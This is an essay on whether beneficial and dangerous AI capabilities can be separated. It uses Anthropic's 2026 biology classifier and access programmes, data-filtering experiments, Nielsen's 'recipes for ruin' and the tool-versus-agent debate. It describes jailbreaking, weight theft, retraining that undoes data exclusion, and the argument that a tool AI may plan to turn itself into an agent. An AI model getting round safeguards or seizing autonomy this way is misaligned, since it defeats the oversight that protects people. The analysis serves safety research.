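# Critics who argue that beneficial and dangerous AI capabilities cannot be separated

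## What separating beneficial from dangerous AI would mean

AI companies and many scientists hope to speed up the helpful uses of AI, especially in medicine and research, while holding back dangerous ones such as help with making weapons. This requires *separation*, which means getting the beneficial capabilities of AI without the dangerous ones. Several groups of critics doubt that anyone can do this, or can do it for long. In 2026 one company publicly tried to do it in biology, which gives the debate a concrete case to examine.

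### Biology questions on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American AI company, released Claude Fable 5. It was the most capable model the company had offered to the general public, but it would answer almost no questions about biology. A *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, ran alongside it. When the classifier detected biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

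On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It went further this time partly because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and partly because the models had become better at real scientific work. One of its tests used adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use for delivery. Testers asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, yet models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models at it. A gene therapy company would pay for that skill, which would also help someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

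*Dual-use* skills and technologies can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The problem is older than AI, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives examples from ordinary medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. In both cases, the laboratory work looks much the same whether the scientist wants to help people or harm them. A classifier's only input is the request, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to disguise theirs as normal research.

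An exercise with a benign purpose showed the overlap more clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes how six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and three had only general microbiology expertise. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had produced better plans than any of the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Although there were only six teams and the graders' figure was not measured, Anthropic treated the result as its strongest single sign that the model was approaching the threshold for help with *novel* biological weapons, because a model that can substitute for a scarce specialist can do so for anyone. The company concluded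 that the model fell short of the threshold, but called that judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the block. By then the over-blocking had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*; one observer joked that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it. In testing, this reduced biology handoffs, which now went to a newer model, Opus 5, by about 85%. People could now mostly get answers about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology, but virology, toxicology, molecular design and professional drug development stayed off limits.

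The 85% is a real improvement, but it comes from recognising harmless questions better, which is the easy part of the problem. Anthropic did not find a way to allow useful virology questions while blocking dangerous ones. In a later statement, which it dated to September 2026, the company said biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Those rates count only blocks on content that the classifier was supposed to allow. They leave out a drug developer whose molecular design question goes to Opus 5, because the classifier was built to send it there.

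For those researchers, Anthropic chose to vet the person instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, and in June only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers had it. On 27 August Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, set up with the US government. The same day, it offered 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions to scientists generally, with biologists and chemists still limited to the weaker Opus models. By September the access programme was called the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it gave vetted professionals the updated Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to research and development. Only US organisations could get that model at the time.

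On 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the programme as recently expanded and invited biomedical research organisations to apply. According to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2, which was still Anthropic's top public model in early December, still passes flagged biology questions to Opus 5, and teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for verification. So half a year after the launch, professional biologists can get the full model by passing a check on who they are, but the range of biology questions the public version will answer has barely changed.

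Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly half the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15% that is typical in the field.

### Four places to try it

Fable 5 shows two ways of separating good uses from bad, and there are at least two more. They differ in where the developer or a government steps in.

1. What a model learns. Developers can practise *data exclusion*, leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.
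2. What a model will answer. Here the model may have the dangerous skill, and a *safeguard* stops people from using it. Safeguards include refusals that developers train into the model and filters on requests, such as Anthropic's classifiers.
3. Who may use it. The developer gives the full capability to some people and withholds it from others.
4. Which systems get built. A company could decline to build a *general-purpose model*, one AI model that works across many fields, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. It could build *narrow models* instead, each for one kind of task, as AlphaFold is for predicting protein structure.

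Anthropic separated beneficial from dangerous capabilities in Fable 5 by restricting its answers and who can use it, but the underlying model kept the dangerous capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical *weights*, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, so all the safeguards that keep strangers from using Mythos 5's biology capabilities are outside the model.

This leaves the capability open to theft. Anthropic judged that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the unrestricted biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think such attackers were making this a priority. Other attackers may try to word their prompts to get past the classifiers, which is called *jailbreaking*. The published evidence is mostly about hacking rather than biology, and it is fairly encouraging.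 More than 1,000 hours of outside attempts on the cybersecurity safeguards produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

Restricting who can use a model also has a weakness, because the biologists whose credentials would qualify them for access also have the training to do dangerous work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A scientific career is therefore poor evidence of good intentions, and a vetting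 scheme also has to consider the institution, the project and the laboratory's security. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for select institutions and looks for evidence of good governance and biosafety before granting access. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Cybersecurity is similar. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls the field "inherently dual use", since finding a flaw in software is the first step to both repairing and exploiting it, and the company offers security teams three tiers of access.

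Governments can also draw the line by restricting who may use a model. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a period in 2026 under US export controls, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, some US organisations regained access after the government approved it.

Data exclusion and narrow models could offer stronger protection, because stealing a model's weights does not give a thief skills the model never learned. But data exclusion also withholds those skills from vetted users, so a model that has never learned virology cannot help a vaccine laboratory. A narrow model keeps a useful skill and leaves out most others. A program that predicts protein structures cannot hack into a bank, for example, but its one skill may still be dual-use.

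Narrow and general-purpose models also do not develop in isolation. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic described how an internal general-purpose model rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source models that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules. In just under four weeks, it made them about four times faster on average, and Anthropic is releasing the improved code to everyone. Anyone who wants to rely on narrow tools has to account for general models that make those tools cheaper to run and operate them skillfully.

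### The hope under attack

Companies present their work on science as a main reason to want powerful AI. Since May 2025, Anthropic has given researchers free use of Claude through its AI for Science programme because it believes AI could speed up scientific progress significantly. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partners around the world.

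Supporters of such work can defend it as *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vaccines, diagnostic tests and secure software would arrive early, and new weapons would arrive late or never. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Fable 5, writing that the new risks in biology should not materialise ahead of the scientific benefits.

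The definition concerns relative progress, so if AI doubled the speed of all biological research, including work on both vaccines and pathogens, it would accelerate science but not differentially. AI for science meets the definition only if capabilities can be separated, so that defenders get some that attackers do not, or if both sides get the same capabilities and defenders gain more from them. The critics mostly attack the first possibility, so a reply based on the second can survive even if they are right.

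Separation gets harder as a system becomes more general. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and *artificial superintelligence*, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Designing a weapon is intellectual work, so a developer who wanted AGI without that ability would have to remove it and then stop the system from working it out again from the related knowledge it still had.

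Critics mean one of two things when they say that separation fails. The stronger claim is that separation is impossible, because anyone who builds the beneficial capability has also built the dangerous one. The weaker claim is that separation is possible but requires sacrifices and does not last.

The strong claim is false when applied to everything an AI model does, as Fable 5 shows. At launch, more than 95% of sessions involved no handoff. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. By that measure, the safeguards take almost nothing away from most scientific work. The strong claim is much more plausible where the helpful and harmful acts are the same, as with growing a pathogen. There, Anthropic blocked both instead of separating them, then allowed access for people it trusted.

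The case offers more support for the weaker claim. Separating the capabilities disadvantaged the professional biologists who spent the summer with a lesser model. The separation is also hard to sustain because the second-best models keep improving. On a test of designing new binding proteins within 24 hours, Anthropic reports a score of 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, the model it reserved for vetted users in September. Opus 5.5, from the less powerful line of Claude models, scores 82.6% with its safeguards off. By the following season, the less powerful line had a capability that had justified special access, and it now needs safeguards as well.

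If the strong claim is right, society has to choose between accepting the danger along with the science and having neither. If only the weaker claim is right, safeguards delay the danger, and people can argue about how long the delay will last, what must be given up for it, and how to use it.

Three groups of critics raise these doubts. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that any deep understanding of nature can serve harm as well as good, so the danger begins with the knowledge itself, before anyone has built a product. Critics of *tool AI*, which gives answers or predictions and leaves every action to people, argue that the most useful systems will be general and autonomous. They expect competition to favour *agent AI*, which chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A third group argues that "AI for science" is a justification for a race to AGI that the companies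 would be running anyway. Members of this group often think narrow models could deliver much of the promised science without AGI, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics of tool AI believe.

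## Michael Nielsen's argument that deep understanding is dual-use

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Michael Nielsen (2023) wrote that he had spent much of his career on how to speed up science and now wondered whether he had picked the wrong side. Much of his concern about artificial superintelligence is that it could speed up science enormously.

Nielsen argues that deep understanding of nature gives people control over it, which they can use for good or ill. Relativity and quantum mechanics were crucial to modern computing, materials science and molecular biology, and they also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nobody could have learned only the pleasant consequences of quantum mechanics. He concludes that an AI model that learns a field well will pick up the harmful capabilities with the useful ones, as a "package deal". Its developers can train it to refuse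 harmful requests, but that training leaves the knowledge in place, and other people can undo the training or build a model without it.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, makes the same point about medicine. Designing a therapy requires learning to control things like side effects and immune reactions, and someone who can reduce a harmful effect can very often increase it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, finds the same idea in a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that helpful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs".

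An obedient model that only answers questions would supply the same knowledge as an AI with its own goals, so Nielsen's argument holds whether or not tools turn into agents. It applies the strong claim, that beneficial and dangerous capabilities cannot be separated, to understanding in general.

### Recipes for ruin

To show how bad the harmful side could get, Nielsen sets AI aside and imagines an all-knowing oracle. He asks whether it could give a bright teenager an easy recipe for a world-destroying device that takes $10,000 and a month to build. He calls this a *recipe for ruin*. The fuller 2024 definition is a simple, inexpensive recipe that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity.

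Nielsen uses the oracle to separate the question of whether such a recipe exists from the question of whether an ASI could find it. The first depends on physics and on what people can already make, so even someone who thinks talk of godlike machines is silly still has to answer it.

Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, so Nielsen argues from things that resemble one. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes that had evolved a new kind of photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth. Fire is a more familiar example, since one person can start a fire at no cost and destroy a town. These examples show that huge damage doesn't always take huge effort, but they don't show that anything much worse than fire remains to be discovered.

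In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nielsen (2023) describes it in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present states can't reliably stop every individual or small group, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Nielsen's version is more extreme because the dangerous technology in it is cheap and easy, while in Bostrom's it could be expensive. Nielsen also names a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such a technology is extremely unlikely even if governance stays as it is. He expects many positions in between.

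Nielsen had implicitly believed in the friendly world for most of his life, but by the end of 2023 he took Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. A year later he thought that people would probably discover recipes for ruin one day under existing institutions, and by 2026 he found it "very likely" that ASI would discover them. He offers no proof. He thinks physicists and chemists tend to find the idea plausible because they have a feel for how much power is hidden in matter, and that many economists lack that feel. He also says that a detailed, convincing recipe would itself be dangerous, so responsible people won't publish one. That is a good reason for the lack of evidence, but sceptics still have to rely on other people's intuitions.

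A recipe for ruin would do its damage only if four hopes all failed:

1. No such recipe exists.
2. If one exists, ASI can't develop it.
3. If ASI can, the safeguards are strong enough that people can't learn it.
4. If people can learn it, nobody has both the will and the ability to use it.

Nielsen has strong doubts about all four hopes. The need for four separate things to go wrong is less reassuring than it first looks, because the hopes about safeguards and human intentions have to hold for every model and every person, year after year, and a single failure could be enough.

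The hope that ASI can't develop a recipe rests on three barriers, which are intellect, resources and the need for experiments. Some problems may be too hard even for ASI, which would fall far short of an oracle. The physicists who found the Higgs boson were very clever but still had to build an enormous particle accelerator. And no theory of physics would reveal that human bodies use DNA, because that is an accident of history that someone has to observe. Where scientists already have an accurate theory, though, they can discover a lot by thinking. For example, people discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, by working from existing ideas about computation.

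Nielsen expects ASI to overcome many of today's barriers. Those that remain would delay cures as well as weapons. If anything, they would delay cures more, because a drug has to be safe as well as effective.

### Why he doesn't trust safeguards inside models

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that an unrestricted system is easier to build than a safe one. Developers who want a model to understand reality as deeply as possible have a fixed target, because its claims can be checked against reality, whereas making a model safe requires people to agree on which truths are too dangerous to give out. Armies, open-source groups and consumer companies will disagree about which truths those are, and the methods one developer uses to make a model safe can help another make a less restricted one.

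Nielsen's most provocative claim is that *alignment*, the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, speeds up dangerous AI. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from Twitter users and became a public embarrassment. ChatGPT was much politer, largely thanks to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, began developing the method in the mid-2010s. The politer product attracted customers and capital, and a race to ASI followed. In the 2023 essay, Nielsen compares alignment to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, without which nobody would build the bombs. Fable 5 fits this pattern because Anthropic sold it to the public only with its biology safeguards on.

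ChatGPT's history suggests that alignment made chatbots easier to sell. But we can't infer from it how much later ASI would arrive if safety researchers had stayed away, because companies had strong commercial reasons to develop something similar. Nielsen partly concedes this when he calls alignment "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies will pay for anyway. If they will, one more alignment researcher adds little safety but also does little to speed up ASI. Nielsen doesn't want people to abandon alignment. He calls it a subsidiary goal, which helps make ASI safe but isn't the same as making it safe, and he thinks the next researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

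Nielsen looks for safety in the world outside the model. People manage the danger of fire with building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades, rather than with matches that can't burn down houses. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. For biology, he mentions devices that would detect threats in a person's surroundings and respond in real time, and buildings that keep pathogens out, though he acknowledges that both ideas are speculative. Markets are good at supplying safety when customers feel a failure at once, as with aircraft, but bad at it when the harm comes late or falls on someone else, as with asbestos and air pollution. He expects many of the harms of ASI to be delayed or fall on others in this way.

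Nielsen supports differential technological development but denies that safeguards inside models can secure it. In his notes on Bostrom, he even suggests that the real alignment problem is to bring markets and liberal institutions into line with it. Supporting differential development commits him to some form of separation, because nobody can speed up protective technologies without telling them apart from dangerous ones. He can accept that a smoke alarm is more protective than a flamethrower while insisting that the chemistry behind both is the same. On his view, people can separate protective from dangerous technologies in what they build, but he doesn't think anyone can reliably separate protective from dangerous knowledge in a model.

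### Evo 2

A narrow model offers a good test because its developers can choose exactly what it learns. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2, a DNA model, learned from 9 trillion base pairs, the paired chemical units of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, they also made sure the model would not give productive answers about pathogens of humans and other complex organisms.

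The exclusion worked as intended. Nielsen reports that Evo 2 rates real human viruses as biologically implausible and performs extremely badly when asked to generate one. The model kept useful skills in related areas. Researchers used a specialised version to design 285 new viruses that attack bacteria, which doctors might one day use against infections, and 16 of them worked, according to ScienceBlog. But *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion also weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, which vaccine researchers might well have wanted.

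Nielsen writes that Arc Institute's method of excluding dangerous abilities from a model "isn't a serious approach to safety." Further training can restore those abilities. Restoring them can also be profitable, because many gene therapies rely on viruses that can infect people and avoid the immune system. He expects that even if Arc Institute had found a more durable method, military organisations and companies with plausible reasons would build models without it.

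### Experiments on leaving knowledge out

If dangerous biological knowledge can't be separated from beneficial knowledge, a model trained without the dangerous part should either work it out from the rest of biology or become worse at biology generally. Researchers have tested this several times, mostly with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Some models got the full data. For others, the team removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and the team kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering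 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team then asked the models about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. In the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss outside biology. They also resisted deliberate retraining on related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

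O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, though they think anyone trying to undo the exclusion might struggle to get good data. They also acknowledge that the models were small and that the tests measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a weapon-maker needs. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information that someone gave it. That last weakness might be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could give vetted scientists a database of the missing knowledge and keep it from everyone else, so data exclusion need not leave a vaccine laboratory with a useless model.

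One design choice favors Nielsen's argument. To check that the model still knew harmless biology, the team used school and college biology questions but left out virology, because it overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. The experiment therefore separated weapons-related biology from history, physics and common sense, but did not show that it could be separated from virology, where Nielsen's claim is most plausible.

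In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping the neighbouring field of biology. They chose medicine because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They cut individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent figure was only about one 30th. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology.

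The effect also grew with the size of the model. This is some evidence against Nielsen's argument, because if beneficial and dangerous capabilities were inseparable, they should get harder to separate as models learn more. It isn't decisive, since a much more capable model might infer the missing knowledge, and tests on models this small can't rule that out.

In October 2026, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported training narrow protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones, so knowledge of viral proteins was largely separable from knowledge of other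 proteins. To become good at a particular family of viruses, the models mostly needed data on that family, and they did not readily generalise from other families.

However, Maiwald and colleagues agree with Nielsen about durability. They judged the exclusion moderately effective but not durable by itself, and suggested that it may also be necessary to control access to the models or the missing data. This matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, and biology models are usually open-weight.

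Developers may be able to make exclusion last longer. In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported in *DETER* that they had both filtered the data and trained models to be bad at medicine. At one billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. Medicine is again a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and someone might still do the extra training.

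According to *BioTIER* (2026), a tiny fraction of biomedical knowledge concerns methods that could contribute to a catastrophe. Even a small amount of knowledge can be hard to remove cleanly, however. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explains that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so simple filters separate them badly. It proposes marking the hazardous sentences in the training data and teaching the model to refuse questions about them. This leaves the knowledge in the model, protected by the kind of safeguard Nielsen distrusts.

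I think these experiments refute the package deal as a claim about factual knowledge, since a model can learn a great deal of biology without learning all of it. They are much weaker evidence against Nielsen's claim that such a separation won't last once other people have the model, and they barely address his claim about the deep principles that beneficial and harmful uses share.

### Mirror life, and two replies

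Scientists sometimes separate good research from bad without any help from AI, as they did with mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise them, so they could spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. Researchers had been working on some of the basic elements out of curiosity. Then, as Nielsen recounts, many of them joined in publishing a warning in *Science* in 2024 and publicly gave up trying to create mirror bacteria. They continued to work on the related biology.

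This is a success for separation, and understanding made it possible, because scientists needed to know a good deal of biology to see the danger. But separation was easier here than it often is, because few people could have done the work, no industry depended on it, and the scientists could drop it with little loss to medicine. Separation is harder for immune evasion in gene therapy, because the treatment depends partly on the risky knowledge. Nielsen would add that restraint by experts protects people only while the work needs experts, and he expects that ASI will remove that need.

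In a footnote to his 2026 essay, Nielsen concedes that the image of a dial that turns both ways is only a rule of thumb. It doesn't even fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction that starts abruptly at a threshold. He writes that whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good than bad is an empirical question about the universe, and he thinks progress so far shows the two thoroughly mixed. So someone can accept that all deep understanding is dual-use and still expect the good uses to outweigh the bad, for instance because defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

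One reader of the 2025 essay replied that a well-aligned ASI could decline to develop technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have often seen such dangers early. Physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission, and biologists worried about mirror life before anyone could make it. An ASI should be at least as good at foreseeing them. If so, alignment could do what Nielsen says it can't, because it would limit what the system chooses to discover as well as what it tells people.

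Nielsen accepted that one ASI might behave well, but objected that other developers would build their own, with different ideas of what is safe, unless a single organisation became dominant. His colleague Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that if one ASI does come to dominate, aligning it is the goal after all. Nielsen answered that even then alignment is a subsidiary goal, and that companies will probably supply plenty of alignment work. If there are several ASIs, the reader's proposal needs an agreement that binds everyone who builds one, and Nielsen thinks the governance for that is almost entirely absent today.

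## Why critics of tool AI expect science to need general, autonomous systems

Nielsen's argument applies even to an AI that only answers questions. Others in the debate see this kind of AI as the solution because it can't carry out plans of its own. The critics of tool AI reply that scientists and companies won't be satisfied with advice alone, because a system that can act gets more done and may also become more intelligent.

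Being a tool is different from being narrow. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, a self-driving car is a narrow agent, and a chatbot that can answer questions in every science but does nothing else is a general tool. The critics therefore need one argument for autonomy and another for generality.

### Karnofsky and Google Maps

The tool AI proposal dates from a charity review by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. He had to decide whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, which wanted to make sure that a future AGI would have goals that were good for humanity. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had simply assumed an AGI would pursue goals at all.

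Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can pick another, and the software has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both begin by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then displays the action and its likely effects, whereas an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought this would probably be possible even for AGI, and that an AGI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful" and much safer.

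Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. One was that a tool would need to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool could explain what data it needed and why, and people could give it more freedom in one field at a time, once it had proved reliable there. Another was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That is a fair point against the institute, but it doesn't solve the problem of rivals racing to build agents.

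*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same forum, imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. One reader objected that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't send people to Timbuktu. That is true, but Google Maps can only plan routes. The worry is about a general tool that can include itself in its plans, so narrowness gives some protection that being a tool doesn't provide on its own.

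Karnofsky later moved closer to the institute's view. In 2016 he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, that he had once guessed experts had good reasons for not worrying about AI's goals. He had considered the difference between tools and agents a strong candidate for one of those reasons, but getting to know the researchers changed his mind.

### People in the loop

The best-known criticism of the proposal is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence.

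The economic argument is that customers want a task done, not just advice on how to do it. Someone using a map wants to arrive, and would happily skip the driving. An investor can't use advice about a share price that will last only a few microseconds, however good the advice is. Having a person approve each action also takes time, and as the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the total delay. Approval may not add much safety either. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer assistance, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly lost through human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

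A rule from computer engineering, *Amdahl's law*, gives the size of the effect:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the step being improved, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. Even if s is infinite, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay, so faster software can at most double the system's speed.

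Suppose a hypothetical drug programme takes ten years, two of which are spent on thinking (reading, choosing targets, designing molecules and interpreting results), so p is 0.2. AI that does the thinking ten times faster shortens the programme to 8.2 years. Infinitely fast thinking shortens it to eight, a speed-up of 1.25. Suppose also that two of the remaining years go on meetings, handovers and waiting for approval. An agent that eliminated those as well would shorten the programme to six years, saving more time than any tool that only sped up the thinking. But the last six years are experiments and trials, which neither kind of AI can shorten just by thinking faster.

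Laboratories are already using agents for some of that middle portion. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), the two institutes use agents based on Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can make research projects take years.

The same arithmetic shows that the economic argument is much stronger in some fields than in others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cell experiment takes 14 days and a scientist takes one day to approve it. Removing the scientist makes the cycle about 7% faster. If a programmer's test takes ten seconds and its approval takes ten minutes, removing the person makes the cycle 61 times faster. We should therefore expect enormous pressure to remove people in software, but fairly mild pressure in much of laboratory biology, where a cautious institution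 could keep a person in charge of each experiment with little delay. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise attributes AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics to biology's dependence on laboratory work.

### Amodei's virtual biologist

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, accepts most of this reasoning and wants to build the agents. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He meant a "virtual biologist" that would do everything biologists do, including designing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods. It could work on a task for weeks without supervision. He complained that people keep picturing a tool for analysing data instead.

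Amodei acknowledges that cells grow at their own speed, but he thinks a small number of discoveries such as gene editing and genome sequencing, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks more talent could lead to such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come sooner. For example, scientists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

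Running many projects at once partly escapes Amdahl's law, which limits only how fast each project can go. Ten drug programmes in parallel produce ten times as many drugs as one, even if each still takes eight years. Amodei also expects trials to get shorter. Many are long because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A drug with a large effect would need fewer. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. That was a favourable case because the pandemic gave the trials plenty of infections to count. Researchers testing a drug to slow ageing would have to wait for people to age, unless they found an early sign that it was working. Emilia Javorsky, a critic of the AI companies, emphasises such limits in cancer research.

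Even Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. He agrees with the critics that the largest gains need a general, autonomous system. They conclude that nobody can get those gains safely by sticking to tools, but he thinks developers should build the system and work on its risks.

### Whether agents learn better

Gwern's second, more ambitious argument is that agents will beat tools even at answering questions, because a system that chooses its own data, computation and experiments learns more from them.

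The simplest version of the argument is that an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, exactly as a tool does. An agent therefore has every strategy a tool has, plus others, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. The proof also depends on a third assumption, that training finds the best strategy. It is correct about the best possible agent, but it doesn't establish much about the agent a company will get. An agent can also follow worse strategies than any tool could, including disastrous ones, and the proof gives no reason to think that training will avoid them.

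The evidence that systems learn faster when they choose what to test is more persuasive. A chemist trying to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range, would need something like a thousand tests if the doses were chosen at random. If the chemist always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because each one halves it. Statisticians have similar results for more realistic problems, though the reduction in tests is usually smaller. Gwern also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

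However, a tool could tell the chemist which dose to test next, which is the approach Karnofsky had proposed for data collection. The chemist would get the same ten informative results, just a little later. The advantage comes from choosing the data, and a person can still approve each choice when there are only ten. Nobody can approve the millions of moves in AlphaGo's games against itself, but those games were simulated, so a bad move couldn't hurt anyone.

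Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a neural network's choices about which part of an image to focus on or how long to compute before answering. These internal choices improve networks, and nearly every modern model relies on the first kind. But by that standard almost all of today's tools are already agents, and nobody fears that choosing where to focus in an image will lead to an AI takeover. The argument undermines Karnofsky's proposal only when the useful actions take place in the outside world and people can't check them in time.

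To support the case for generality, Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a modern economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that many of the tasks would change before such a project was finished. Bostrom thought one system that could learn new tasks itself would be far more convenient. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI since the 1980s, argued the opposite in 2019. He expected a large collection of narrow services to cost less than a single general system.

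### General models in biology and hacking

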